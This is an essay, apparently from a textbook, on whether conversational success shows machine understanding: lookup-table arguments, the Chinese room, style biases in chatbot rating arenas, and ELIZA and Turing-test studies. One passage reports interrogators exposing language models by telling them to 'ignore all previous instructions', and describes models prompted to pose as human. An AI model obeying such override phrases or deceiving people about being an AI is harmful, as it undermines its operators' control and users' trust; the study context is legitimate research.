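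Sensible replies can still be evidence of understanding. Block says that we normally judge a system's intelligence by its responses, but that these can mislead us. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. His play is good evidence that he is an excellent player until we learn his method, after which it is no evidence at all.

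### The size of the table

Block knew that his machine would be enormous. He cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and calculated that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded strings. Even a table for a conversation of a few minutes is impossible.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character. A bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The figure is low because the preceding letters usually make the next one easy to guess. A message of 100 characters therefore has about 2¹⁰⁰ realistic possibilities, and a sequence of four such messages has about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰. The table needs a reply for each sequence, because the interrogator could send any of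 them. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10⁴⁰ replies.

A language model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) holds about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Even if each reply took up only one bit, a table of that size could hold a reply to every possible message only for messages of about 42 bits, or five characters, so the model cannot be Block's machine.

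An AI system may still contain many stored answers. The size argument applies to open conversation, in which the interrogator may ask about anything. It does not rule out memorised test questions, because a benchmark of a thousand questions requires a table with only a thousand entries.

### A conversation as a proof

Shieber uses this arithmetic to defend the Turing test. He borrows from the *interactive proof*, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter says two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one network, rearranges its dots and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ, and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they are the same, he can only guess, because the rearranged network contains no clue. The chance of guessing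 correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give Victoria strong reason to believe him.

Conversation can work similarly. The first step of Shieber's argument is a more exact version of Dennett's point that a quick test can reveal wide competence. Suppose we say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of messages. We draw k series at random, and the system replies sensibly to at least 75% of them. If it lacked the general capacity, the probability of this result would be less than

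e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

A lookup table that covers only the questions an interrogator happens to ask can be small, but one that covers half of all possible questions must be about half as large as the complete table. A system that relied on a table to do well on a random sample of possible questions would therefore need an astronomically large table.

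Finally, Shieber needs a limit on how large a machine can be. Physicists have calculated that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. The table below shows how long the interrogator's side of the conversation must be, at one bit per character, for the number of possibilities to exceed this limit and some others.

| Limit on storage | Bits | Length at which the possibilities exceed it |
|---|---|---|
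| A model with 405 billion 16-bit parameters | 6.5 × 10¹² | 43 characters |
| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 266 characters |
| Physicists' limit for the universe | 10¹²⁰ | 399 characters |
| Shieber's cruder, more generous limit | 10²⁰⁰ | 665 characters |
| A limit 1,000 powers of ten higher still | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 3,987 characters |

Even the last of these is only about 800 words, which takes four minutes to say. Errors in the physics therefore barely affect the conclusion.

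The argument is more sensitive to how the interrogator chooses the questions. The formula assumes random, independent draws from all possible conversations, but real interrogators prefer certain topics, so a developer who stores replies to common remarks will do better than the formula suggests. Shieber also notes that a transcript is weaker evidence for a third party than for the interrogator, because a reader cannot tell whether the questions were unpredictable. Someone who watches a company's demonstration cannot tell either.

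The machine must also be cut off from outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other judge. Like Jones at chess, it needs almost no storage and can do as well as the people it copies.

### Whether size matters

These calculations belong to *computational complexity*, the study of how the resources a task needs grow with the size of the task. The table grows exponentially, since each extra character of conversation doubles its size. A program that works out its replies from reusable parts can handle a longer conversation with little extra storage.

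A large enough lookup table could converse like a person for any fixed length of time, so the task is computable in principle. A sceptic who says that no computer could do it in practice would have to show that every successful program needs almost as much storage as the table. Nobody has shown this, and language models are evidence against it, because they hold long, sensible conversations with a tiny fraction of that storage.

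Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and argue that if a compact program can answer almost anything, the natural explanation is that it represents concepts and reasons with them. We can treat compactness as evidence of understanding rather than as part of what understanding is. This avoids an odd consequence that would otherwise seem to follow, that of two programs with identical replies, one could understand simply because it was smaller. Even as evidence, compactness needs to come with wide competence, since ELIZA was very compact and understood nothing.

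Block replies that size does not matter. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if no one could build it. (He also suggested that his machine might fit in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the physical limit on information holds however finely matter divides.) If the defender adds that the system must also avoid exponential growth, Block says this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

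This correctly answers the question of whether sensible conversation constitutes intelligence, and Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable. He asks a different question, whether a real machine that passed an unrestricted test could have done so by using a table. It could not, and the two positions are compatible.

For anyone weighing evidence, Shieber's is the more useful question. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the different ways in which a system without understanding might work. Then:

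P(success | not U) = P(success | W₁) × P(W₁ | not U) + P(success | W₂) × P(W₂ | not U) + …

A machine that uses a complete lookup table (W₁) is certain to succeed, so P(success | W₁) is 1. But no machine that fits in the universe could hold such a table, so P(W₁ | not U), the probability that a machine without understanding uses one, is zero for any such machine. Block's machine therefore doesn't make success without understanding any more likely, and someone who doubts that a language model understands has to point to another way it could have succeeded. Shieber claims only that Block's argument against the Turing test fails, and leaves open whether some other argument succeeds.

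### Shortcuts, and where the table comes from

Block suggested that a machine with a modest store of conversations and a few of ELIZA's techniques might do as well as most people. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks this suggestion has misled many readers. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he allows the interrogator messages of up to 500 characters, drawn mostly from 10,000 common words. He estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages, so the number of entries needed for 50 exchanges has more than 17,000 digits, and a few techniques like ELIZA's would not reduce it much.

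He also shows what a shortcut involves. Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The full table has a separate branch for Pradeep, another for Michio, and so on for every name. A programmer could merge these branches by having the program store the name in a labelled slot and insert it when needed, but the program would then be keeping track of something its replies depend on. Each such shortcut makes it less like the LOOK-UP program, with its stored distances, and more like EQUATION, with its formula. Whether enough of these shortcuts would add up to understanding is a real question, but a separate one from whether Block's machine understands.

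McDermott mainly argues that if a lookup table passed the Turing test, we could not simply dismiss it as unintelligent.

McDermott first asks where the table came from. If a vast team of actors wrote the replies, the interrogator is really communicating with the actors after a delay, and McDermott would disqualify the machine as he would a person at the other end of a radio link. But suppose instead that an ordinary computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she does for an hour. In an hour it can receive only a finite number of different inputs, so an automatic procedure could work out its reply to each of them and store the results, without anyone having to think up replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the program, and he argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the program.

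This is a good reason not to assume that every possible table is a mere recording of other people's thoughts. But the last step is doubtful, because the same procedure would turn EQUATION into LOOK-UP. We would run the formula for every time on a list, store the distances and delete the formula. The answers on the list would stay the same, but the system would no longer represent how distance depends on time, and on a model-based account that is the change that matters. McDermott needs a reason to think that transforming a program without changing its replies also preserves its understanding, which is the claim Block argues against.

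### Searle's room

Searle argues against what he calls "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind in the same sense that people do. He imagines a program whose Chinese replies nobody can tell from a native speaker's. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with the program's instructions written out in English. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other characters. The people outside find the replies excellent, but he has no idea what any of the characters mean.

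Searle argues that he does not understand Chinese in the room, even though he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese. His reason is that a program has only syntax, or rules about the shapes of symbols, and syntax is not sufficient for meaning. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. But he thinks brains understand because of their particular biological powers, and that a program simulating a brain would not produce understanding, just as one simulating a rainstorm would not make us wet.

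According to the *systems reply*, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system does understand it. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

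Defenders of the systems reply can say they would expect the man not to understand Chinese even after he memorises the rules. He cannot tell us in English what the last message was about, but if we ask him in Chinese, he writes a correct and detailed answer. His head contains two sets of abilities with almost no connection between them, and he can report on only one, so his ignorance does not show that nothing in his head understands Chinese. Searle thinks it absurd that a man and some memorised rules could add up to a second understander, and he complains that his critics merely assume that the system understands. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Searle, who needs a further premise to get from "the man does not understand" to "nothing there understands" and supports it mainly by how implausible the alternative seems.

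According to the *robot reply*, the room does not understand because it is isolated from the world. If the computer controlled a robot that could see, move and handle things, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. Searle answers that signals from the robot's camera would reach him as more symbols, and that he could follow rules that moved the robot's arm without knowing there was a robot. He adds that people who make this reply already concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, because they also require causal contact with the world.

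The robot reply gives up strong AI as Searle defined it. It is still a serious proposal about what machines need to understand, because the connection between a symbol and a hamburger might matter even if the man in the room is unaware of it. People know very little about how signals from their eyes reach the brain, yet their words still refer to what they see.

Searle's claim is much stronger than Block's. Block describes one program that does not understand, but he thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right, and that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent. Searle thinks that no program is enough for understanding, however compact or sophisticated. The size calculation therefore rules out Block's machine as an explanation of a real success, but it does not affect Searle's argument, because his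 room may contain any program.

If Searle is right, and computers have nothing relevant to understanding apart from their programs, the prior odds that a computer understands are zero, and its successes can't raise them. But he grants that the room might answer every question as well as a Chinese speaker. His conclusion therefore doesn't help us decide whether to rely on a system, because a room that understood nothing, in his sense, could still be completely reliable.

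### Whether language models still resemble the room

Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese room is persuasive in large part because it relies on a picture of how AI worked in 1980. Some thought experiments, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, stay just as persuasive when technology changes. Kim thinks the Chinese room is different because we picture a man turning the pages of a rule book, which makes it seem obvious that nobody understands.

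Kim finds two assumptions in the Chinese room picture. The first is that someone wrote the rules in advance and that the symbols are related only in the ways those rules state. But in a language model, training shapes the internal numbers, and related words and concepts come to have systematically related representations. The second assumption is that the system has no access to what it is processing. Kim cites experiments in which models sometimes correctly reported a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity, although even the best model did so only about 20% of the time.

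Kim says that none of this refutes Searle or proves that language models understand. Searle's argument also applies to rules that no programmer wrote, because he could sit in the room with a trained model's parameters and do its arithmetic by hand. A model with 405 billion parameters needs very roughly 800 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word, so at one per second he would take about 25,000 years to produce each word, and he still would not know what it meant. The related representations that Kim describes would be patterns in the numbers Searle wrote down, and he would call them more syntax.

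Kim weakens the support for the premise that nothing else in the room understands. We can easily feel sure of that premise when we imagine a man with a book, but it is much harder when we imagine a process that takes thousands of years to produce a word and in which the numbers systematically reflect how things in the world are related. Our intuitions about such a process are weak evidence either way, and Searle's argument works only if they are reliable.

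Kim proposes replacing the question of whether a system understands with three separate questions: how well its internal states reflect the structure of the world, how far it has access to those states, and whether it has conscious experience. He rates the Chinese room high on experience, because the man inside is conscious, and near zero on the other two. These ratings are questionable. The man does not experience understanding Chinese, so it is odd to credit his experience to the system whose Chinese is in dispute. The rule book in Searle's 1980 thought experiment could not be a complete table if it produced good replies to any message and still fitted inside a room. By Shieber's argument, it would have to exploit regularities in the language and in what people say about the world, so it would need much of the structure that Kim finds in language models.

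## How style shapes people's ratings of AI answers

Style, unlike a lookup table, might explain some of a language model's success in open conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a contract often can't check the answer, but they can see whether it is detailed, tidy and confident. If people approve of answers with those features whatever the content, a system can earn high ratings without knowing its subject.

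Much of the evidence comes from *rating arenas*, websites where the public compares AI models. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better answer. The user then learns which models wrote the answers. The operators combine the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and the French government has run one called Compar:IA since October 2024.

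### From votes to a ranking

Arenas usually rank models with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula for turning wins and losses into scores. It gives every AI model a strength. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, then:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the votes between them, and a model whose strength is higher by 1 wins about 73%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Arenas usually rescale these strengths to a scale like the one used for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

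"Strength" here covers anything that wins votes, including style. To separate the two, researchers add a term:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γd)))

Here d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and γ (gamma) measures how much that difference affects votes. Suppose A and B are equally able, but A writes longer answers with more headings and bold text, so that γd is 0.5. A then wins 62% of the votes. Without the style term, the formula would give A a lead of 0.5 in strength, or about 87 points on the chess-like scale. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of this false lead more precise but would not correct it.

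The adjustment works because no model writes the same way every time. In some comparisons, A's answer is as short and plain as B's. If A's lead disappears in those comparisons, style probably explains the lead.

The researchers who ran Chatbot Arena introduced this method, called *style control*, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold phrases and list items in each answer. For each feature, they divided the difference between two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, so 20 extra tokens count far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival, a fairly typical difference, would win about 56% of the votes.

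Controlling for style changed some models' positions considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. The arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

### What wins votes

In the largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA on 116 models. When they adjusted only for formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. But long answers tend to contain more bold text. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure, using the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, the increase fell to 11%.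 Answers one standard deviation longer than their rivals had 8% higher odds of winning, and those with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds.

These effects are modest on any single vote. Raising the odds by 11% turns an even chance of winning into about 53%. But when a model uses bold text and lists in most of its answers, the small advantages add up. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live ranking in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

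Bold text was less strongly linked to votes in longer conversations. After a single question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 16% higher odds of winning, compared with 3% after several questions. Voters who have seen more of a model may rely less on how its answers look. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continue may differ in other ways from those who stop. The platform's own paper, *compar:IA* (2026), acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully before they vote.

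Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, collected votes on ten chatbots that AI agents had trained from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and to a website compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which the lengths differed and the voter chose a winner. It won 57% of these votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

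The researchers also fitted a style-controlled ranking to 795 votes. They then gave the agents the votes on their own chatbots, let them train the chatbots further, and ran a second round, which gave 1,096 votes for the ranking. The table compares the style terms with those from Chatbot Arena. Each number is the value of γd when an answer has one standard deviation more of the feature than the other answer, so 0.5 again means a 62 to 38 split.

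| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Headings | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Style matters in every column, but the features that matter most differ from column to column. Part of this variation is chance, since the RSI Arena samples are small. For example, the first-round figure for length is compatible with no effect. The features also tend to occur together, so the formula can't reliably separate their effects. The evidence that longer and more structured answers win votes is therefore much stronger than the evidence about any one feature.

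Huang and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the chatbots' scores on standard tests. The ratings had almost no relation to scores on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). The chatbot with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten in the voters' ratings. It produced very long reasoning that users couldn't see, and about 9% of the time it used up its length allowance before replying.

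The votes were still related to ability, since overall progress across 12 tests had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings. With only ten chatbots, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so it's unclear from this study exactly how weak the link with mathematics is. But the study does show that a chatbot can be good at mathematics without this raising its public ratings much.

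Confidence is harder to count than bold text, so Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model judge which of two answers showed more of a given trait in 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. They then measured how well the judgements matched users' votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The score combines how far the judgements and votes agree beyond chance with how often the trait distinguishes the two answers. Better structure scored 0.17, greater length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. If one answer had been better structured in every pair, a score of 0.17 would mean that users chose the better-structured one 58.5% of the time.

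Answers that acknowledged limitations or uncertainty did slightly worse than others, with a score of −0.05. Voters seem to penalise the doubt that a system with understanding should express when the evidence is weak. The comparison between structure and correctness needs more caution, because an AI model can easily identify which answer has more headings but will sometimes be wrong about which is more accurate. Such errors would make correctness look less important to voters than it is.

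Experts seem only somewhat less influenced by length than non-experts. In a second set of 10,000 comparisons, Findeis and colleagues found scores for length of 0.30 and 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts.

### Models that copied a manner

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows that a language model can imitate another model's style without gaining much of its knowledge. The researchers trained weaker language models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which answer was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

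A perfect copy might do about as well. If raters called 40% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, it would also score 70%.

But on tests with an answer key, which covered factual knowledge, coding and a broad set of academic subjects, the imitators did no better than before their training, and sometimes did worse. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both models wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitator's was confident and completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters who lack expertise or the time to check can miss such errors.

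In this experiment, the ratings were poor evidence of knowledge. Raters would have given high scores to a model that knew as much as ChatGPT, but they also gave high scores to models that knew much less, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

The broader claim that imitation transfers only style has not held up. In 2023, a model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions was already nearly as accurate as ChatGPT on similar questions. Developers have since trained smaller models on a stronger model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *TraceForge* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a model whose developers passed on reasoning ability to smaller models in this way. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that training on the responses of reasoning models often improves performance significantly, though *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small models can struggle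 to learn from much stronger reasoners. Learning by imitation is therefore not good evidence today that a model has copied only a style. The finding about the raters still applies wherever people judge answers they can't check, however the model was trained.

### The case for trusting the votes

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well it performs on sustained and consequential tasks. There are several reasons to think this goes too far.

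Good structure can be part of a good answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they were learning. Good structure is also linked to understanding, because a writer has to know which points matter to emphasise the right ones. That link is weak unless voters notice what is on a list, and not just that there is one, because the imitation models put false claims into well-formed lists.

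Length can reflect quality too. One chatbot in RSI Arena gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens and came last even after the adjustment for style. In the second round, its median rose to 508 tokens, and its gap with a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. Those ratings allow for length, so the longer answers probably contained more of what people wanted. LMSYS noted in 2024 that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

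Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting a ranking for style didn't bring it closer to tests that use an answer key. It should have done so if style only misled voters. They compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index had a correlation of 0.72 with the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. The formatting adjustment slightly reduced agreement on all seven measures they used, although each difference could be due to chance. These results don't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. However, the comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had moved furthest, so we can't use it to judge whether the adjustment was right about them.

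Correct answers also win votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained AI models to predict which of two answers on the website Stack Exchange had received more votes. As the training data grew to 15 million pairs of answers, the models got better at detecting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the point, and they became less sensitive to style, so the votes must carry information about correctness. Many Stack Exchange voters know the subject, though, so the result is weaker evidence about visitors to an arena.

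*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested expert judgement more directly, using practising lawyers. An AI model produced legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks. When lawyers compared two versions, they preferred the one meant to be better about 67% of the time. This is well above chance but far from perfect, and the versions meant to be better may also have looked better.

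People may also care more about substance when they need help with a problem of their own. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to talk to five AI coaches about matters such as sleep and fitness, in 155 conversations. The participants ranked the coaches overall, on substance (such as relevant advice and a grasp of the person's goals) and on style (such as tone and conciseness). The substance ranking matched the overall ranking. The favourite coach led on every measure of substance, but another coach beat it on style. Participants particularly disliked encouragement from a coach that offered little else.

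The study was small, and all five coaches used the same underlying model. The participants also judged the substance themselves. Yang and colleagues describe a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences their scores for particular qualities. Someone who liked a coach may have rated its advice more highly as a result. The results are good evidence that people want substance from a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they can recognize it.

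### Why more votes cannot settle the question

Suppose that A's answer about a drug is three times as long as B's, and that answers like A's win 62% of the time. Perhaps the extra length impresses voters. Or perhaps the extra sentences describe a side effect that B left out, and voters reward A for that. We can add a term q for any advantage of A's answer that neither the models' strengths nor the style measurements capture:

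P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γd + q)))

Nobody has measured q, so the fitted formula leaves it out. If longer answers also tend to be more complete, γ combines the effects of length and completeness. In the extreme case, voters don't care about length at all, but each extra unit of length comes with enough extra content to raise q by 0.5. The fitted γ would then be 0.5, the same as if voters were responding to length alone. The votes would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which was true.

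In part of the data behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated two answers that the same model had written to the same message, so a difference in ability between models can't explain their preferences. They still tended to prefer the longer answer, but the measured features, including length, predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One answer may also be more complete than the other, so even this comparison doesn't isolate style.

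### An experiment that could

To isolate style, researchers have to change it themselves and keep the content fixed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas do this, and LMSYS were already planning randomised trials in 2024. A version designed to find out what ratings reveal about knowledge could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect correct answers to questions in a subject such as medicine, and make a second copy of each with a serious error in it.
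2. They rewrite every answer in a plain style and a polished one, and independent experts confirm that both versions make the same claims.
3. They show randomly chosen pairs to raters. The raters don't know who or what wrote the answers, because a label can change a judgement too.

The pairs that differ only in style would give the true value of γd for a polished style, and those that differ only in accuracy would give a corresponding value, α, for correctness. The most informative pairs would set a plain, correct answer against a polished, wrong one. If γd were 0.5 and α were 1.5, the correct answer would win 73% of the time. If α were only 0.3, the wrong answer would win 55% of the time, and a high rating would be very poor evidence that a system knew the subject. The value of α probably depends on the subject and the raters' expertise, so one such experiment could not answer the question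 for every arena.

Experiments have only partly answered how style shapes people's ratings of AI answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had headings and other formatting, and the other was in plain prose. The two people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, but 60 verdicts are too few to rule out an even split. Five AI models judged the same pairs, and four of them chose the formatted answer more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. This difference matters because developers often use AI judges in place of human raters.

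Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, ran a larger randomised experiment in which 312 people had to find an embassy on a map with a chatbot's help. One version of the chatbot was friendly and the other was brief and direct, but both gave directions along the same route. People with the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation, by about 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133. 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct version.

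The friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and occasionally remarked on the surroundings, so the content differed slightly. Still, the friendlier chatbot was more useful as well as more pleasant, which is a reason not to treat style as mere decoration. Both versions used the same language model, so being more useful doesn't necessarily show greater understanding. A third group, who had written directions and no chatbot, did best.

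## How expectations shape people's judgements of AI

People judge a reply partly by what they believe about its author. A vague question that seems shrewd from a psychiatrist can seem lazy from a call-centre worker. Conversations with one of the first chatbots showed how much meaning users can read into replies because of their beliefs. Researchers have since measured this effect by changing what people believe about the author while keeping the text the same.

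### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA, the short program that imitated a psychiatrist, turned people's statements into questions by rules that took no account of what most of the words meant. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the rules with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program scans the sentence for words on its list of keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the templates that belong to this keyword. One of them fits any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you", and it splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
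3. A matching rule drops the first part, puts "What makes you think I" before the third part and adds "you" at the end. The program replies "What makes you think I hate you".

The reply would work equally well with "bore" or "admire" in place of "hate", because the program copies the third part without interpreting it.

Some replies seem more perceptive. If a user types "I know everybody laughed at me", ELIZA can ask who in particular they are thinking of. Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" often have a specific person or event in mind. He therefore ranked "everybody" above "I" in the list of keywords, and the program only applied his ranking.

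When ELIZA finds no keyword, it outputs an empty remark or returns to something the user said earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user says early on that their boyfriend made them come there. Later the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA outputs a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had only reused an earlier phrase, but a reader can easily take the question for a clever guess about the relationship.

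Weizenbaum chose the psychiatrist's role for ELIZA because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA worked best when users had been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. They credited it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that, as Weizenbaum pointed out, they had supplied themselves. In this setting almost any reply is acceptable, so a program that understands nothing can easily succeed.

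The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to attribute human qualities to a simple program. In the best-known story about it, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read everyone's conversations with ELIZA, according to an account by Richard Wallace quoted on a Seton Hill University page. Her outrage is weak evidence that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want their diaries to be private, but it does show that she had told the program things she wouldn't have told him.

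Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would lead observers to say "I could have written that" and stop regarding it as intelligent. The same approach is not yet possible with a large language model, because nobody can explain its workings in a few pages.

### Judging who is human

Expectations can distort the judgements people make in Turing's imitation game. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with current systems in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and recorded the judges' questions and the reasons for their decisions.

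Jones and Bergen kept Turing's format of one interrogator, one person and one machine, and showed both conversations side by side on a split screen. Earlier studies mostly used a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. The three-party version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

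The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player was an interrogator in four rounds and a human witness in four others. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages.

GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The *persona* set also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, served as comparisons. The table shows each system's win rate, or how often the interrogator chose it as the human.

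| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell a system from a person, they would pick it as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, and significantly more than half the time in both groups. This means they could detect a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

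Five minutes is a short test, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new Prolific participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time thus helped people recognise ELIZA but not the language models.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, and how the conversation flowed (23%), though some said only that they could just tell.

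Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Their verdicts also tended to be accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something that any AI should know. Ignorance counted in a witness's favour, which is a problem for treating a win as evidence of understanding. In UC San Diego's account, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would.

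Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's picture of a human, or departs from their picture of an AI. This would explain how a machine can beat real people at seeming human, since real people vary and many of them don't match what a stranger expects. It would also explain ELIZA's occasional wins. Some interrogators chose it because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In 1966, ELIZA benefited because people mistook it for a good listener. About 60 years later, people expect an AI to be polite and helpful, so listening badly helped ELIZA pass as human.

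One objection is that the persona works only because interrogators don't associate slang and lower-case letters with AI. Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. To succeed in a three-party test, a machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it faces, so seeming plausible is not enough. They conclude that a model can't succeed through superficial tricks alone, although it might fail for superficial reasons.

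The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. The second half is only partly right. A model that couldn't give fluent, relevant replies would probably have lost however much slang it used, and keeping up a character for 15 minutes while a stranger asks anything they like takes some knowledge of how people talk and behave. But a direct comparison doesn't stop interrogators from choosing by superficial signs. If they expect humans to be casual and slightly ignorant, they will pick the witness who seems more so.

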